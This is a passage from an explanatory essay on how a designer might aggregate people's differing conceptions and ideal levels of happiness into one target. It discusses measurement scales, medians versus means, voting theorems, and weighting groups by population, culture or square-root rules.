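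The study is therefore good evidence that few of these people define happiness as luck, but much weaker evidence that they leave good circumstances out of it. It also has no participants from Germany, Russia, Japan or Korea, where the dictionary entries put luck or fortunate circumstances first. The researchers recruited people in public places and by word of mouth, and most participants had full-time jobs. People with less security might give luck a larger role.

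### Why there is no midpoint

Suppose some of the designer's users count circumstances as part or all of happiness, while others count only feelings. The first group is judging how things are going for a person, and the second is judging how the person feels. Ratings of ideal calm and ideal excitement can share a scale because both measure how much of a feeling someone wants, but good fortune and contentment have no common scale, just as a town's altitude and population have none.

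*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) offers a way to make this precise. It classifies scales by how far you can change their numbers without losing information. A statistic is appropriate for a scale if it still holds after any of those changes. The median is appropriate for ranks, for instance, because the same person stays at the median if you renumber the ranks without changing their order.

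| Kind of scale | Example | Permitted changes | Appropriate centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories (nominal) | Numbers on football shirts | Any swap of labels | Most common category |
| Ranks (ordinal) | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | Median |
| Quantities with equal steps (interval) | Temperature in Celsius | Changing the unit or the zero point | Mean |
| Quantities with a true zero (ratio) | Length | Changing the unit | Mean |

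Conceptions of happiness are categories, so any numbers assigned to them are arbitrary and their average fails the scale test. Suppose a survey codes luck as 1, feeling as 2 and virtue as 3. If half of a group chooses luck and half chooses virtue, the mean is 2, which suggests that the group believes happiness is a feeling, although nobody chose that answer. If the survey had coded virtue as 2 and feeling as 3, the same answers would have a mean of 1.5, which corresponds to none of the three conceptions.

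The problem is easier to miss with only two categories. If luck is coded as 0 and feeling as 1, an average of 0.6 means that 60% of people chose feeling, not that their shared conception of happiness is three-fifths of the way from luck to feeling.

Under Stevens's rules, researchers should not average ranks, but he conceded that doing so often gives fruitful results. Oishi and colleagues averaged luck scores that were effectively ranks, since the step from 0 to 1 need not equal the step from 2 to 3. It is similarly unclear whether the steps on a happiness scale are equal enough to average. Averaging categories is harder to justify, because they have no order for an average to reflect even roughly.

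Statisticians have disputed whether the classification should govern data analysis in general. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using it to guide the design of statistical software, and argue that its users ignore old criticisms and newer methods. One can accept their objection and still reject the mean of 2 in the example, because a different choice of labels would have changed the result.

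### Four lives

The designer might measure fortune and contentment instead of averaging the conceptions of happiness based on them. A life could get a score for each, and the program could aim for the average of the two. These scores can be quantities, or close to it, so Stevens's point about categories no longer applies.

In a hypothetical group of four people, the first two have good health, secure jobs and loving families. The first is content and the second is miserable. The third and fourth have lost their jobs, their homes and most of their good health. The third is content anyway, and the fourth is miserable. For simplicity, each life scores 1 or 0 for fortune and 1 or 0 for contentment.

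| Life | Luck-based score | Feeling-based score | 50/50 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortunate and content | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fortunate and miserable | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unlucky and content | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unlucky and miserable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The index works well for the first and last lives, since people with either conception would put the first above the last. The two mixed lives are a problem because the index rates them as equally happy, and neither group accepts that. People with a luck-based conception think the fortunate, miserable person is happier, while people with a feeling-based conception think the unlucky, content person is.

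Changing the weights does not produce a better compromise. If fortune has weight *w* and contentment has weight 1 − *w*, the index is

*I* = *wL* + (1 − *w*)*F*

where *L* is the score for fortune and *F* is the score for contentment. The fortunate, miserable life then scores *w* and the unlucky, content life scores 1 − *w*. Any weight above 0.5 puts these two lives in the luck-based order, and any weight below 0.5 puts them in the feeling-based order.

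Even the result of the 50/50 weighting depends on the units. If contentment ran from 0 to 10 while fortune still ran from 0 to 1, adding the scores with equal weights would put the unlucky, content person far ahead. The designer therefore has to decide how much good fortune is worth a given amount of contentment. Neither conception implies an answer, because under each one the other score doesn't count.

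When the index gives the fortunate, miserable person and the unlucky, content one the same score, it treats them as equally happy rather than recording a dispute about which is happier. A defender of the index might say that a tie is the right result when people disagree, because it shows no favouritism and a public body may have good reason to be neutral. But if the fortunate person moves to a slightly better flat, their score for fortune rises a little and the index ranks their life above the other. People with a feeling-based conception still disagree, so the tie was not a record of their disagreement.

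The share of users who hold each conception also doesn't determine how much fortune and contentment should count within a single life. If a survey found that 60% of users have a luck-based conception and 40% a feeling-based one, the designer could set *w* at 0.6, but this would make fortune count one and a half times as much as contentment, even if no user thinks it should.

A better argument for the same weights starts from users' own scores. If every user scores each life from 0 to 1 by their own conception, and we treat a full point as equally important to each of them, the average score is exactly 0.6*L* + 0.4*F*. This could be a fair way to choose among options when people disagree, if the assumption about equal importance holds. But the average is a compromise between evaluators, and this argument gives no reason to call it an amount of happiness.

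### Combining without averaging

The best reply for a single target is that a happy life may need both good fortune and an inner state. Aristotle held a view of this kind in the *Nicomachean Ethics* in the fourth century BC. He argued that happiness is virtuous activity of the soul, but that it also needs external goods. People use some of these, such as friends, riches and political power, to carry out noble actions. The lack of others, such as good children, takes the lustre from happiness. He thought this need for prosperity explains why some people identify happiness with good fortune and others with virtue.

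Aristotle's example of bad fortune is Priam, the king of Troy, who prospered for most of his life but met disaster in old age. He remarks that nobody calls a person happy who has ended like that. He therefore suggests that a happy person acts with complete virtue and has enough external goods throughout a complete life.

Aristotle's inner element is an activity, not a feeling, although he believed that virtuous people take pleasure in acting well. His view therefore doesn't combine the two conceptions that divide the designer's users. But the users could borrow its structure and say that a person must be both fortunate enough and content enough to be happy. This conjunction behaves differently from a weighted sum.

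Suppose that fortune and contentment are each scored from 0 to 100, and that 50 is enough of either. Someone with 100 for fortune and 10 for contentment averages 55, as does someone with 55 for both, but only the second person is happy under the conjunction. A weighted sum, unlike a conjunction, lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other.

Aristotle also gives virtuous activity more importance than good fortune, his other requirement for happiness. He holds that happiness consists in virtuous activity, and he calls the gifts of fortune "mere additions" that human life needs. A happy person who suffers misfortunes like Priam's will not reach blessedness, but can never become miserable, because they will never do anything hateful or mean. Someone with every external good but no virtue lacks what happiness consists in. So when equal weighting gives a lucky life without virtue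 the same score as an unlucky but virtuous one, Aristotle has a reason to prefer the virtuous life.

A conjunction can pass the holder test, since Aristotle held one and many people today may well do so. But it is a third conception, not a midpoint between the other two. People with a purely feeling-based conception would deny that the unlucky but content person is unhappy, and they would want an argument before changing their minds. To find out whether the users hold a conjunction, the designer would have to ask them whether happiness requires both good luck and good feelings, because averaging the answers of those who named only one would not reveal it.

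If the target were a strict conjunction, making an unlucky, miserable person content would also count for nothing, because that person would still be unlucky. A program that aimed to maximise the number of happy people would therefore concentrate on those who lack only good fortune or only contentment, and neglect those who lack both. The designer could give partial credit for progress, but would then have to decide how much improvement in fortune equals a given improvement in contentment, which brings back the problem of the exchange rate.

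Many dictionaries list both luck and feeling under a word for happiness, but a numbered list of senses usually shows that a word is ambiguous, not that it requires both. A Norwegian can call a lucky person *lykkelig* in one sense and a joyful person *lykkelig* in another, without implying that anyone has to be both. If the word is ambiguous, each of the mixed lives in the four-lives example is happy in one sense and unhappy in the other, and there is no fact about which is happier overall until someone says which sense they mean.

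A few dictionary entries connect the two ideas. The Estonian entry for *õnnelik* describes a lucky person who "therefore has a reason to be glad and satisfied". By this definition, good fortune justifies the feeling, so someone who is fortunate but miserable lacks a feeling that their circumstances warrant. This comes closer to a combined conception than a list of separate senses does, but it still gives no way to weigh fortune against feeling.

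If the word is ambiguous, the simplest remedy is to ask about each meaning separately. Oishi and colleagues suggest something similar for international surveys, which could ask people how lucky and fortunate they feel as well as how happy they are. A question about feeling lucky would not measure people's circumstances, since a miserable person may overlook real advantages. But separate information about circumstances and feelings could show the designer that one user needs a job and another needs treatment for depression, when both would score 0.5 on the index.

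## Maximum or moderate happiness

Luck and feeling have no common scale, but researchers can ask everyone how much happiness is ideal and record the answers on a single scale. The designer of the assistant program can then average the answers without combining two different subjects. However, different kinds of average can produce different targets.

### Ideal life satisfaction

*Happiness maximization is a WEIRD way of living*, by the psychologist Kuba Krys and his colleagues, reanalysed two international surveys. The first, which Ed Diener and colleagues published in 2000, covered 7,167 college students in 41 countries. The second, which Krys and his collaborators collected, covered 12,819 people in 49 countries. Many countries took part in both. The abstract gives the combined total as 61 countries, though the paper's tables cover up to 66.

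Both surveys used the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a set of statements such as "I am satisfied with my life". Participants rated how well the statements described them and how much "the ideal or perfect person" would agree. In the newer survey, answers ran from 1 ("doesn't describe him/her at all") to 9 ("describes him/her exactly"), with 5 for "moderately" and 7 for "very well".

Only about 15% of participants in the newer survey put the ideal level of happiness at the maximum, although 97% put it at "a little happy" or above. In Germany 86% of participants put the ideal at "very happy" or above, as did 84% in Iceland. In Bhutan 81.5% put it below "very happy", as did at least 70% in Ghana, Nigeria, Japan and Pakistan.

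The average ideal was 7.45 in north-western Europe and 6.51 in the other countries. This gap of 0.94 points is less than half the distance between "very well" and "exactly". Krys and colleagues report it as an effect size of *d* = 1.93, which is not comparable with the 0.32 for ideal excitement. They divided the gap by the spread of country averages, while the figure for excitement uses the spread of individuals, which is much larger. The midpoint between the two averages is 6.98, very close to "very happy".

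Ideals were higher in countries that were more WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). An index of these features correlated at .56 with the average ideal, and at .51 after adjusting for people's actual satisfaction. But in the newer survey's chart of ideals, Australia is fourth from the bottom and the United States is next to China in the lower half.

It is also unclear whether these answers describe the person participants would like to be or the person they think they ought to be, as Krys and colleagues acknowledge. One statement on the scale is "In most ways my life is close to my ideal". A participant who thinks a perfect person never stops trying to improve might expect that person to agree only moderately, but could still want a great deal of happiness for themselves.

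The disagreement between maximum and moderate ideals is mostly about when to stop increasing happiness. More than 70% of participants had an ideal above their actual level, so a program that made them somewhat happier would be an improvement on either view. About a quarter did not want to be happier, though they were below the maximum. A program aimed at the maximum would keep trying to make these people happier, and a government can make the same mistake. Krys and colleagues describe how the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, told Japan to address its students' comparatively low life satisfaction. The students' answers were above the midpoint of the scale, and nobody had checked how satisfied they wanted to be.

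Krys and colleagues suggest that high ideals arose where life was comparatively safe. Ideals were higher in countries with cool, wet climates, less disease in the past and fewer natural disasters (correlations of .53, .41 and .34, adjusted for actual satisfaction). They attribute north-western Europe's unusually good conditions to the Gulf Stream, a warm Atlantic current.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. Neighbouring countries share religions, trade and history as well as weather, so the 60 or so countries are not independent tests. The paper illustrates the Gulf Stream's effect by comparing Paris with much colder Vladivostok, but Vladivostok is on the eastern side of its continent, where winters are generally harsher. Vancouver, on a western coast at about the same latitude as Paris, has mild winters without the Gulf Stream. The designer doesn't need to settle this, because the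 origin of an ideal does not show whether it would make a good target.

### Ideal levels of seven goods

Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, asked people to choose levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem for their own lives, from 0 to 100, and to write down the IQ and lifespan they would like. The first study had 2,392 participants in nine regions. The second had 5,650 in 27 nations, not counting people who were excluded because they lived elsewhere or failed an attention check.

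On average, people chose 70 to 80 out of 100. More than a third of participants in the first study wanted perfect health, but fewer than one in ten chose maximum happiness. The wording may explain part of this difference, since 100 meant "only happiness, no sadness ever". Someone who wants to be able to grieve for a friend cannot choose 100, even if they want to be as happy as possible the rest of the time.

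Hornsey and colleagues predicted more moderate ideals in what they call holistic cultures, meaning those influenced mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. These traditions tend to present good and bad experiences as connected and constantly changing. In the second study, the average rating across the five goods was 71.8 in holistic cultures and 78.2 elsewhere.

A habit of avoiding the ends of rating scales could produce the same result, but two findings count against that explanation. The two groups gave similar answers about the ideal society, which they rated on the same kind of scale. People in holistic cultures also wanted shorter lives when they wrote in a number instead of using a scale, with a median of 85 years compared with 90 elsewhere. When the question included an imaginary pill for eternal youth, the median was 100 years in holistic cultures and 150 elsewhere.

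Some countries rank similarly in the two research teams' data, and others rank very differently. Japan, Hong Kong and South Korea have low ideals in both. Germany is second from the top in Krys and colleagues' chart but fifth from the bottom of Hornsey and colleagues' 27 nations, with an average of 72.2. Indonesia is in the lowest quarter of the chart but has the fourth-highest average of the 27 nations, at 81.7.

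Some disagreement is to be expected, since Hornsey and colleagues' averages cover five goods, not just happiness. Their country averages also vary between studies. Chile's fell from 79.5 in the first to 74.7 in the second, a change almost as large as the gap between holistic and other cultures. The evidence for moderate ideals in parts of East Asia is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that north-western Europeans have the highest ideals is weaker, because it seems to depend on asking about a perfect person's life satisfaction.

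### Mean, median and mode

Suppose five of the designer's users rate their ideal happiness at 9, 9, 9, 6 and 5 on the nine-point scale. The mean is 7.6, which is nobody's ideal. The median and the mode (the most common answer) are both 9.

| Target | Total distance from the ideals | Total squared distance | Users who get their ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 (mean) | 8.4 | 15.2 | 0 |
| 9 (median and mode) | 7 | 25 | 3 |

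In the table, the median has the lower total distance and the mean has the lower total squared distance. If the designer lowered the target from 9 to 8, three users would be one point further from their ideals and two would be one point closer, so the total distance would rise by one. Squaring gives large misses much more weight, so a target of 9, which misses the last user's ideal by 4 points, adds 16 to the squared total for that user. The mode gives the largest number of users exactly what they want.

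The median does not depend on how far the minority's answers are from the majority's. If the last two users had both answered 1, the median would still be 9, but the mean would fall to 5.8. The mode can be far from what most of the group wants. If the ideals were 1, 1, 5, 6 and 7, the mode would be 1 even though three of the five users want at least 5. On a scale from 0 to 100, the mode may also depend on people's preference for round numbers.

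The median always passes the holder test when an odd number of people answer, because someone gave the middle answer. But only one person in a thousand might hold that ideal, while everyone else wants much more or much less.

Hornsey and colleagues had to deal with extreme answers, which can distort a mean. When offered eternal youth, 29.3% of participants in the first study wanted to live forever, and a single such answer makes the mean infinite. The median was 120 years. A few participants wanted an IQ above 1,000, so the researchers treated every answer above 228, the highest recorded score they could find, as 228 before calculating the mean.

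### Putting the target to a vote

The median has another advantage if users vote on the target. Preferences are single-peaked when each person has one favourite point on a line and likes points less the further they are from it on either side. Someone whose ideal is 6 then prefers 7 to 8 and 5 to 4, but could prefer either 4 or 7, since those points are on opposite sides of the peak.

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median ideal beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Suppose the ideals are 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9, so the median is 6. If someone proposes 7 instead, the voters with ideals of 3, 5 and 6 vote against it. If someone proposes 5, the voters with ideals of 6, 8 and 9 vote against it. Any proposal on one side of the median is opposed by the median voter and everyone on the other side,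 who together form a majority.

The maximum would therefore do badly in a vote among the participants in Krys and colleagues' newer survey. About 85% of them placed the ideal below the maximum, so the median ideal is also below it and would beat it in a vote if their preferences are single-peaked. This vote counts every participant equally, and weighting the countries differently could change the median.

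Surveys of ideals measure which level of happiness people like most, but not whether their preference falls steadily on either side of that level. Suppose one user thinks a life should be either ecstatic or austere, and so ranks the levels high, low, middle. If a second user ranks them low, middle, high and a third ranks them middle, high, low, then low beats middle by two votes to one, middle beats high, and high beats low, so majority voting gives no winner. Preferences like the first user's are probably uncommon for happiness, but to find out, the designer would have to ask users how they rank the other levels as well as which is their ideal.

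### Exaggerated answers

Users who know that their answers will set the target may be tempted to exaggerate. In the original group, the user whose ideal is 5 can answer 1 instead, which lowers the mean from 7.6 to 34 / 5 = 6.8, closer to that user's real ideal. The user whose ideal is 6 has the same incentive, and if both answer 1, the mean falls to 5.8. The users who want 9 cannot offset this by exaggerating upward because 9 is already the top of the scale.

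The median stays at 9 throughout. A user below the median can only raise it, by giving an answer above it. If one of the users who want 9 falsely answered 6, the median would fall to 6, and that user would be worse off.

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which rules have this protection when preferences are single-peaked. If a rule must also look only at people's ideals, treat everyone alike and never choose a target that everyone would want to change in the same direction, it has to take the median, either of people's answers alone or of those answers plus some fixed ones. If the designer adds two fixed answers of 7 to the original five, the median of the seven is 7, and still nobody gains by exaggerating. The designer can therefore favour moderation without encouraging false answers, but would need a reason for choosing 7.

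Participants in an anonymous survey have little reason to exaggerate. The median still helps when some people habitually choose the ends of a scale, because an answer of 1 instead of 3 does not change a median of 7.

### More than one dimension

The median's advantages depend on the options lying on a single line. Suppose the designer wants one target that covers both excitement and calm. Ana's ideal is 1 for excitement and 5 for calm, Ben's is 9 and 5, and Chloe's is 5 and 9. Each prefers whichever target is closer to their ideal. The table gives the distance from each person's ideal to three possible targets.

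| Excitement, calm | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4, 6 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| 6, 8 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 1.4 |

Ana and Chloe prefer (4, 6) to (5, 5), Ben and Chloe prefer (6, 8) to (4, 6), and Ana and Ben prefer (5, 5) to (6, 8). The votes form a cycle even though everyone has a single ideal and wants to be as close to it as possible.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that this trouble is the normal case. When there are two or more dimensions and voters judge options by distance from their ideals, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other, even one far from everyone's ideal, unless the ideals are balanced in a special way. Whoever chooses the order of the proposals can therefore control the result.

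The designer could avoid votes and take the median of each feeling separately. This gives (5, 5), which is nobody's ideal. The result also depends on which quantities the questionnaire asks for. Suppose it asked instead for the total of the two feelings and for how far excitement should exceed calm. The totals would be 6, 14 and 14, and the differences −4, 4 and −4, so the medians would be 14 and −4. That means 5 for excitement and 9 for calm, which is Chloe's ideal.

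The mean is about (5, 6.3) under either description, but it rewards exaggeration. Separate medians resist exaggeration but can change with the choice of questions, so with several dimensions the designer has to choose between the two methods.

### Ideals around a circle

Averaging is even harder when the options form a closed loop, as times of day do. Suppose the assistant schedules one enjoyable activity a day, at the same time for two users. One prefers midnight and the other prefers 11:54 a.m. The halfway time, going the shorter way round the clock, is 5:57 a.m. If the second user's preference moves to 12:06 p.m., the halfway time becomes 6:03 p.m., so a 12-minute change in one answer moves the target by about 12 hours.

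A better rule for combining ideals would not solve the problem. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky proved in 1980 that when ideals can be anywhere on a circle, no rule can meet three modest conditions at once: small changes in the ideals cause only small changes in the result, it doesn't matter who holds which ideal, and if everyone holds the same ideal, the result is that ideal.

The reason is easiest to see with two users who start with the same preferred hour. Let the first user's preference move gradually once round the clock while the second's stays fixed, and then let the second's do the same while the first's stays fixed. The result ends each trip where it began, so it goes round a whole number of times. Because the rule treats the users alike, this number is the same for both trips, and the total is even. But if the two preferences move round together, the users always agree, so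 the result must go round exactly once. We can gradually change the separate trips into the joint one, and under a rule without jumps this cannot change the total number of turns. The total would have to be both even and equal to one, so no such rule exists.

The affect circle mostly avoids this difficulty, because few people have misery as their ideal. If all the ideals are within one part of the circle, the designer can treat that part as a line. The theorem matters for questions such as which time of day people prefer, where the answers might fall anywhere in the 24-hour cycle.

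### Whether the answers are only ranks

The mean of 7.6 is correct only if the steps on the scale are equal. If the step from 8 to 9 is twice as large as the others, an answer of 9 counts as 10, and the mean of the five users' ideals becomes 41 / 5 = 8.2. That is a tenth of the way along the longer step, or 8.1 on the original labels. The median is still the answer labelled 9. Black's result also still holds, because single-peaked preferences require only an order of options, not distances between them.

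Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that unequal steps between answers threaten much of happiness research. Many surveys ask people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Suppose everyone in one group is pretty happy, while another group is half very happy and half not too happy. If the answers are scored 3, 2 and 1, the groups have the same average. Changing the score for "very happy" to 10 gives the second group the higher average, while changing only the score for "not too happy" to −10 gives it to the first.

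The problem remains even if happiness follows a bell curve in both groups. Let the first group have the higher mean, *μ*₁, and the second group the larger variance, *σ*₂². One can stretch the top of the scale by replacing each level of happiness *h* with *e*^(*ch*), where a larger *c* stretches it more. Everyone keeps their place in the order, but the second group's mean becomes higher whenever

*c* > 2(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / (*σ*₂² − *σ*₁²)

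If the means differ by 0.1 and the variances are 1 and 1.5, any *c* above 0.4 reverses the comparison. When the first group has the larger variance, stretching the bottom of the scale can also reverse it.

In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) applied such stretches to 59 countries in the World Values Survey. When they stretched the top of the scale until happiness in the average country was as unequal as wealth in the United States, Nigeria came first. When they stretched the bottom to the same degree, Nigeria came last and Sweden rose from 24th to 5th. They also found that groups seem to use the answer options differently, which no single adjustment to the scale can correct.

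These stretches are large, and people may not use scales that unevenly. *The Comparability of Subjective Scales*, published by the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, compares people's scales to measuring sticks. The sticks might be bent, change length over time or differ between people, but they can still give useful measurements if they are only slightly bent.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, found in experiments that people's use of scales departs only mildly from equal steps. They then recalculated more than 30,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers, allowing for such mild departures. The direction of an effect rarely changed, but its size relative to other effects and its statistical significance often did. Another version of the paper, with more than 40,000 estimates, also finds relative sizes unreliable but reports that significance,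 like direction, is largely robust.

Estimates of the harm from unemployment show why relative sizes matter for policy. Assuming happiness follows a bell curve, Bond and Lang estimated that a one-point rise in unemployment reduces average life satisfaction as much as a 1.73-point rise in inflation. Modestly stretching the top of the scale lowers this figure to 1.00, and stretching the bottom in the same way raises it to 2.06. Unemployment is harmful in all three cases, but a government deciding how much inflation to accept to reduce unemployment would get a different answer in each.

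These studies concern how happy people are, but ratings of ideal happiness use the same kinds of scale. If Kaiser and Lepinteur are right, the designer can have some confidence in which of two groups has the higher average ideal, provided that both use the scale in the same way. The designer can be less confident in the exact level of a mean target. A median avoids that problem, but people still have to mean the same thing by their answers. If "very happy" describes a stronger feeling in Bhutan than in Germany, a median of "very happy" for the two countries combined does not refer to a single level of happiness.

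## Weighting by population, by culture and by individual

A mean or median for several countries also depends on how much each country's answers count. For *k* groups with averages *m* and weights *w*, the weighted mean is still *C* = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*m*ₖ, and the weighted median is the answer with half of the total weight on each side. The designer of the assistant program can set the weights for either one in at least three ways.

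| Scheme | Weight of a group | What counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Sample weighting | Its participants / all participants | Every participant |
| Population weighting | Its people / the people in all groups | Every person |
| Culture weighting | 1/*k* | Every culture |

### Weighting by who took part

Anyone who takes the plain mean of pooled survey answers is weighting places by sample size, though few people would defend that as a principle. In the meta-analysis by Tsai and colleagues, 52% of the participants were in the United States, but Hong Kong was more over-represented relative to its population. About one person in 2,500 took part in Hong Kong, compared with one in 20,000 in the United States and one in 1.1 million in mainland China. A plain mean therefore gives someone in Hong Kong about 450 times the weight of someone in mainland China. India, the most populous country, is not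 on the list of places where researchers collected the data, so its weight is zero or close to it.

The designer can correct for uneven sampling by weighting each answer by the number of people the participant represents. This doesn't help with places that have no participants, and other imbalances, such as age and education, remain unless the designer corrects for them separately. The average participant was 26 years old, and 61% came from university samples. Older participants wanted less excitement, by about 0.006 points per year of age on the five-point scale, after adjustment for how much excitement they actually felt. If that pattern holds for adults in general, a sample 20 years older would want about 0.12 points less excitement on average, or 0.15 standard deviations.

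### Four averages from the same answers

This comparison of the schemes uses five groups from the meta-analysis. On the standardised ratings, ideal excitement averages 0.68 for European Americans, 0.64 for South Koreans, 0.59 for Taiwanese, 0.53 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese participants. The 2020 censuses counted about 1,410 million people in mainland China, 126 million in Japan, 52 million in South Korea and 24 million in Taiwan. The United States census counted about 192 million non-Hispanic white people, the closest official category to "European American".

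The designer could weight the five groups equally, or treat the East Asians as a single bloc, with an average of 0.53, and give it the same weight as the European Americans.

| Weighting | European American share | East Asian share | Average ideal excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| By participants | 56% | 44% | 0.59 |
| Two equal blocs | 50% | 50% | 0.61 |
| Five equal cultures | 20% | 80% | 0.54 |
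| By population | 11% | 89% | 0.53 |

The highest and lowest averages differ by less than 0.08, while the standard deviation among individuals is about 0.48. The choice of weighting scheme moves the target by at most about 0.15 standard deviations, the same as making the sample 20 years older. If harm grows with the square of the distance between the target and a person's ideal, and everyone's harm counts equally, population weighting does the least harm. Weighting two blocs equally instead would increase the harm by only about 2%.

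The example is only illustrative, because the means come from two statistical models. One compares European Americans with East Asians as a whole, and the other compares the four East Asian groups. Each adjusts for how much excitement its own participants felt. Weighting the four East Asian means by number of participants gives 0.48, while the first model gives 0.53 for all East Asians. This difference is about two-thirds of the gap between the highest and lowest averages in the table.

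The population-weighted figure also still depends on sample sizes within China. Chinese answers have 78% of the weight, but the *Supplemental Materials for A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* lists about two-thirds of the Chinese participants as Hong Kong Chinese. Hong Kong has about 7.4 million people, so the average relies largely on a small and unusual part of China to represent the rest.

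Weighting matters more when groups' scores are further apart or the groups are very different in size. For example, the midpoint of 6.98 for ideal happiness gave north-western Europe as much weight as all the other countries together. If north-western Europeans made up 3% of the people, weighting by population would lower it to 6.54.

### Where one culture ends and another begins

Weighting by culture requires a list of cultures, and the choice of list affects the result. The average for two equal blocs is higher than the average for five equal cultures mainly because East Asia gets half the weight in the first case and four-fifths in the second. Yet it is hard to justify treating East Asia as one culture on the grounds that its people have similar ideals. South Koreans and Japanese differ in ideal excitement by *d* = 0.85, while European Americans and East Asians as a whole differ by only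 0.32.

The same problem arises within each of the five groups. Suppose the designer splits Japan into east and west, and both halves have the same average as before. There are now six cultures, Japan's share of the vote rises from 20% to 33%, and the average falls from 0.54 to 0.50, although nobody has changed their mind. Splitting European Americans into northerners and southerners would instead raise it to 0.57. In general, splitting a culture with average *m* into two identical halves changes the overall average by

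(*m* − *C*) / (*k* + 1)

where *C* and *k* are the average and the number of cultures before the split. Anyone who wants to move the target can therefore do so by arguing for a finer division on one side. Population weighting does not have this weakness, because the weights of the two halves add up to the weight of the whole.

If the designer groups people by how similar their ideals are, the groups will depend on which feeling is compared. For excitement, South Koreans are much closer to European Americans than to Japanese. For calm, the Japanese and Taiwanese averages (1.01 and 1.02) are close to the European American average (0.98), and the South Korean average is the lowest, at 0.80. The South Korean figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 1.16), so the right grouping is unclear even for calm alone.

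Individuals can be as hard to classify as countries. Tsai and colleagues counted immigrants from East Asia as East Asian if they had spent less than ten years and less than half their lives in the United States or Canada, and as East Asian American if they had spent more than ten years and at least half their lives there. Someone who moved at 12 and is now 23 fits neither group, having been there for 11 years but only 48% of their life. About a third of all participants were outside the three main groups, including 444 whom researchers had recorded as multiracial. A study that compares groups can reasonably leave these people out, but doing so is much harder to defend in a target meant to include everyone. Under culture weighting, a person's influence would also depend on which group the designer put them in.

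Cultures are still real, and country, language and religion are all workable ways to separate them. The designer could choose one in advance and stick to it. But "one culture, one vote" is not a complete rule until someone has made and defended that choice.

### Persons or peoples

Mainland China has about 3,900 times as many people as Iceland, which has about 360,000. If the designer gives the two countries equal weight, one Icelander's answer counts as much as those of about 3,900 Chinese people. Nothing about an Icelander's happiness seems to justify this, since a badly chosen suggestion from the assistant program does no more harm to someone from a small culture than to someone from a large one.

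Under population weighting, Icelanders hardly affect the result. If every one of them changed their ideal happiness from 1 to 9 on the nine-point scale, the average for the two countries would rise by about 0.002. Members of a small culture such as Iceland's may also share many ideals that differ from the majority's, so the same people get a poor fit on many questions. An individual with unusual tastes in music, by comparison, may have ordinary tastes in food, and so gets a poor fit on only some questions.

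The disagreement is partly about whose interests a fair procedure should represent. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls imagined representatives of whole peoples agreeing on fair terms for dealing with one another, without knowing how large their own people was. A representative who might speak for Iceland would have a reason to reject population weighting. If each representative instead spoke for one person, without knowing whether that person lived in China or Iceland, the person would be 3,900 times as likely to be Chinese, and the representative would have a reason to prefer population weighting. Philosophers such as Thomas Pogge object to Rawls's starting point for a related reason. They hold that individual human beings, not nations or cultures, are the ultimate units of moral concern.

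A person can accept Pogge's view and still want to protect small cultures, because people depend on them. The philosopher Will Kymlicka argued that a culture gives its members meaningful options, and that a majority can outvote a minority on decisions the minority's culture needs to survive. For example, someone who values calm gets nothing from a quiet festival if all the neighbours have stopped attending. This is a good reason to care about how a welfare target affects a culture, but it supports giving small cultures extra weight in an average only if the extra weight helps protect them.

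Giving each culture an equal vote would often do little to protect a small one. Suppose there are 200 cultures, Icelanders want a happiness of 9, and the other 199 cultures average 6. The target is then 6.015. Icelanders have far more influence than their numbers would give them, but the target is still almost exactly the average of the other cultures. In the five-group example, culture weighting moves the target slightly further from the Japanese average than population weighting does, because the other small groups all want more excitement. A separate target or a right to opt out would protect a way of life more reliably.

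Culture weighting has a better defence if each answer is a guess at one correct ideal, because errors that a whole culture shares do not cancel out. If the correlation between the errors of any two people in the same culture is *ρ*, then *n* answers are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent answers. If *ρ* is 0.025, the share of the variation in ideal excitement that lies between European Americans and East Asians, the formula gives about 40 for Iceland and 40 for China. Beyond a few thousand people, a larger population adds almost nothing, so the best estimate gives both countries the same weight.

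This argument treats cultural differences as errors, and it also assumes that each culture errs independently. China, Japan, Korea and Taiwan share a long history of Buddhist and Confucian thought, and if their errors are alike, giving them four votes out of five gives them too much weight. The designer would have to measure how closely cultures are related, which is harder than counting them.

A designer who weights by population still has to decide which people to count. If the program has users in only three countries, the world's population is irrelevant to how well the target fits them. Birth rates and migration also change each country's population, so the target can drift over the decades even if every culture's ideals stay the same.

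### Square-root weights

A compromise is to weight each group by the square root of its population. The idea comes from Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, who in 1946 considered an assembly where each country's delegate votes the way most of that country's citizens want. A citizen changes the delegate's vote only if the other citizens are tied. If the other *n* citizens each vote yes or no as if by tossing a fair coin, the chance of a tie is approximately

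√(2 / (π*n*))

A citizen's chance of deciding the delegate's vote is about 0.8% when *n* is 10,000 and 0.08% when *n* is 1 million. The larger country has 100 times as many citizens, but its delegate needs only ten times the power to give citizens of both countries the same chance of affecting the assembly's decision.

With square-root weights, the Chinese share in the five-group example falls from 78% to 50% and the Taiwanese share rises from 1% to 7%. The average is still 0.53, because the groups that gain weight include some above it and some below it. An Icelander counts as much as 62 people in China, compared with 3,900 under culture weighting and one under population weighting.

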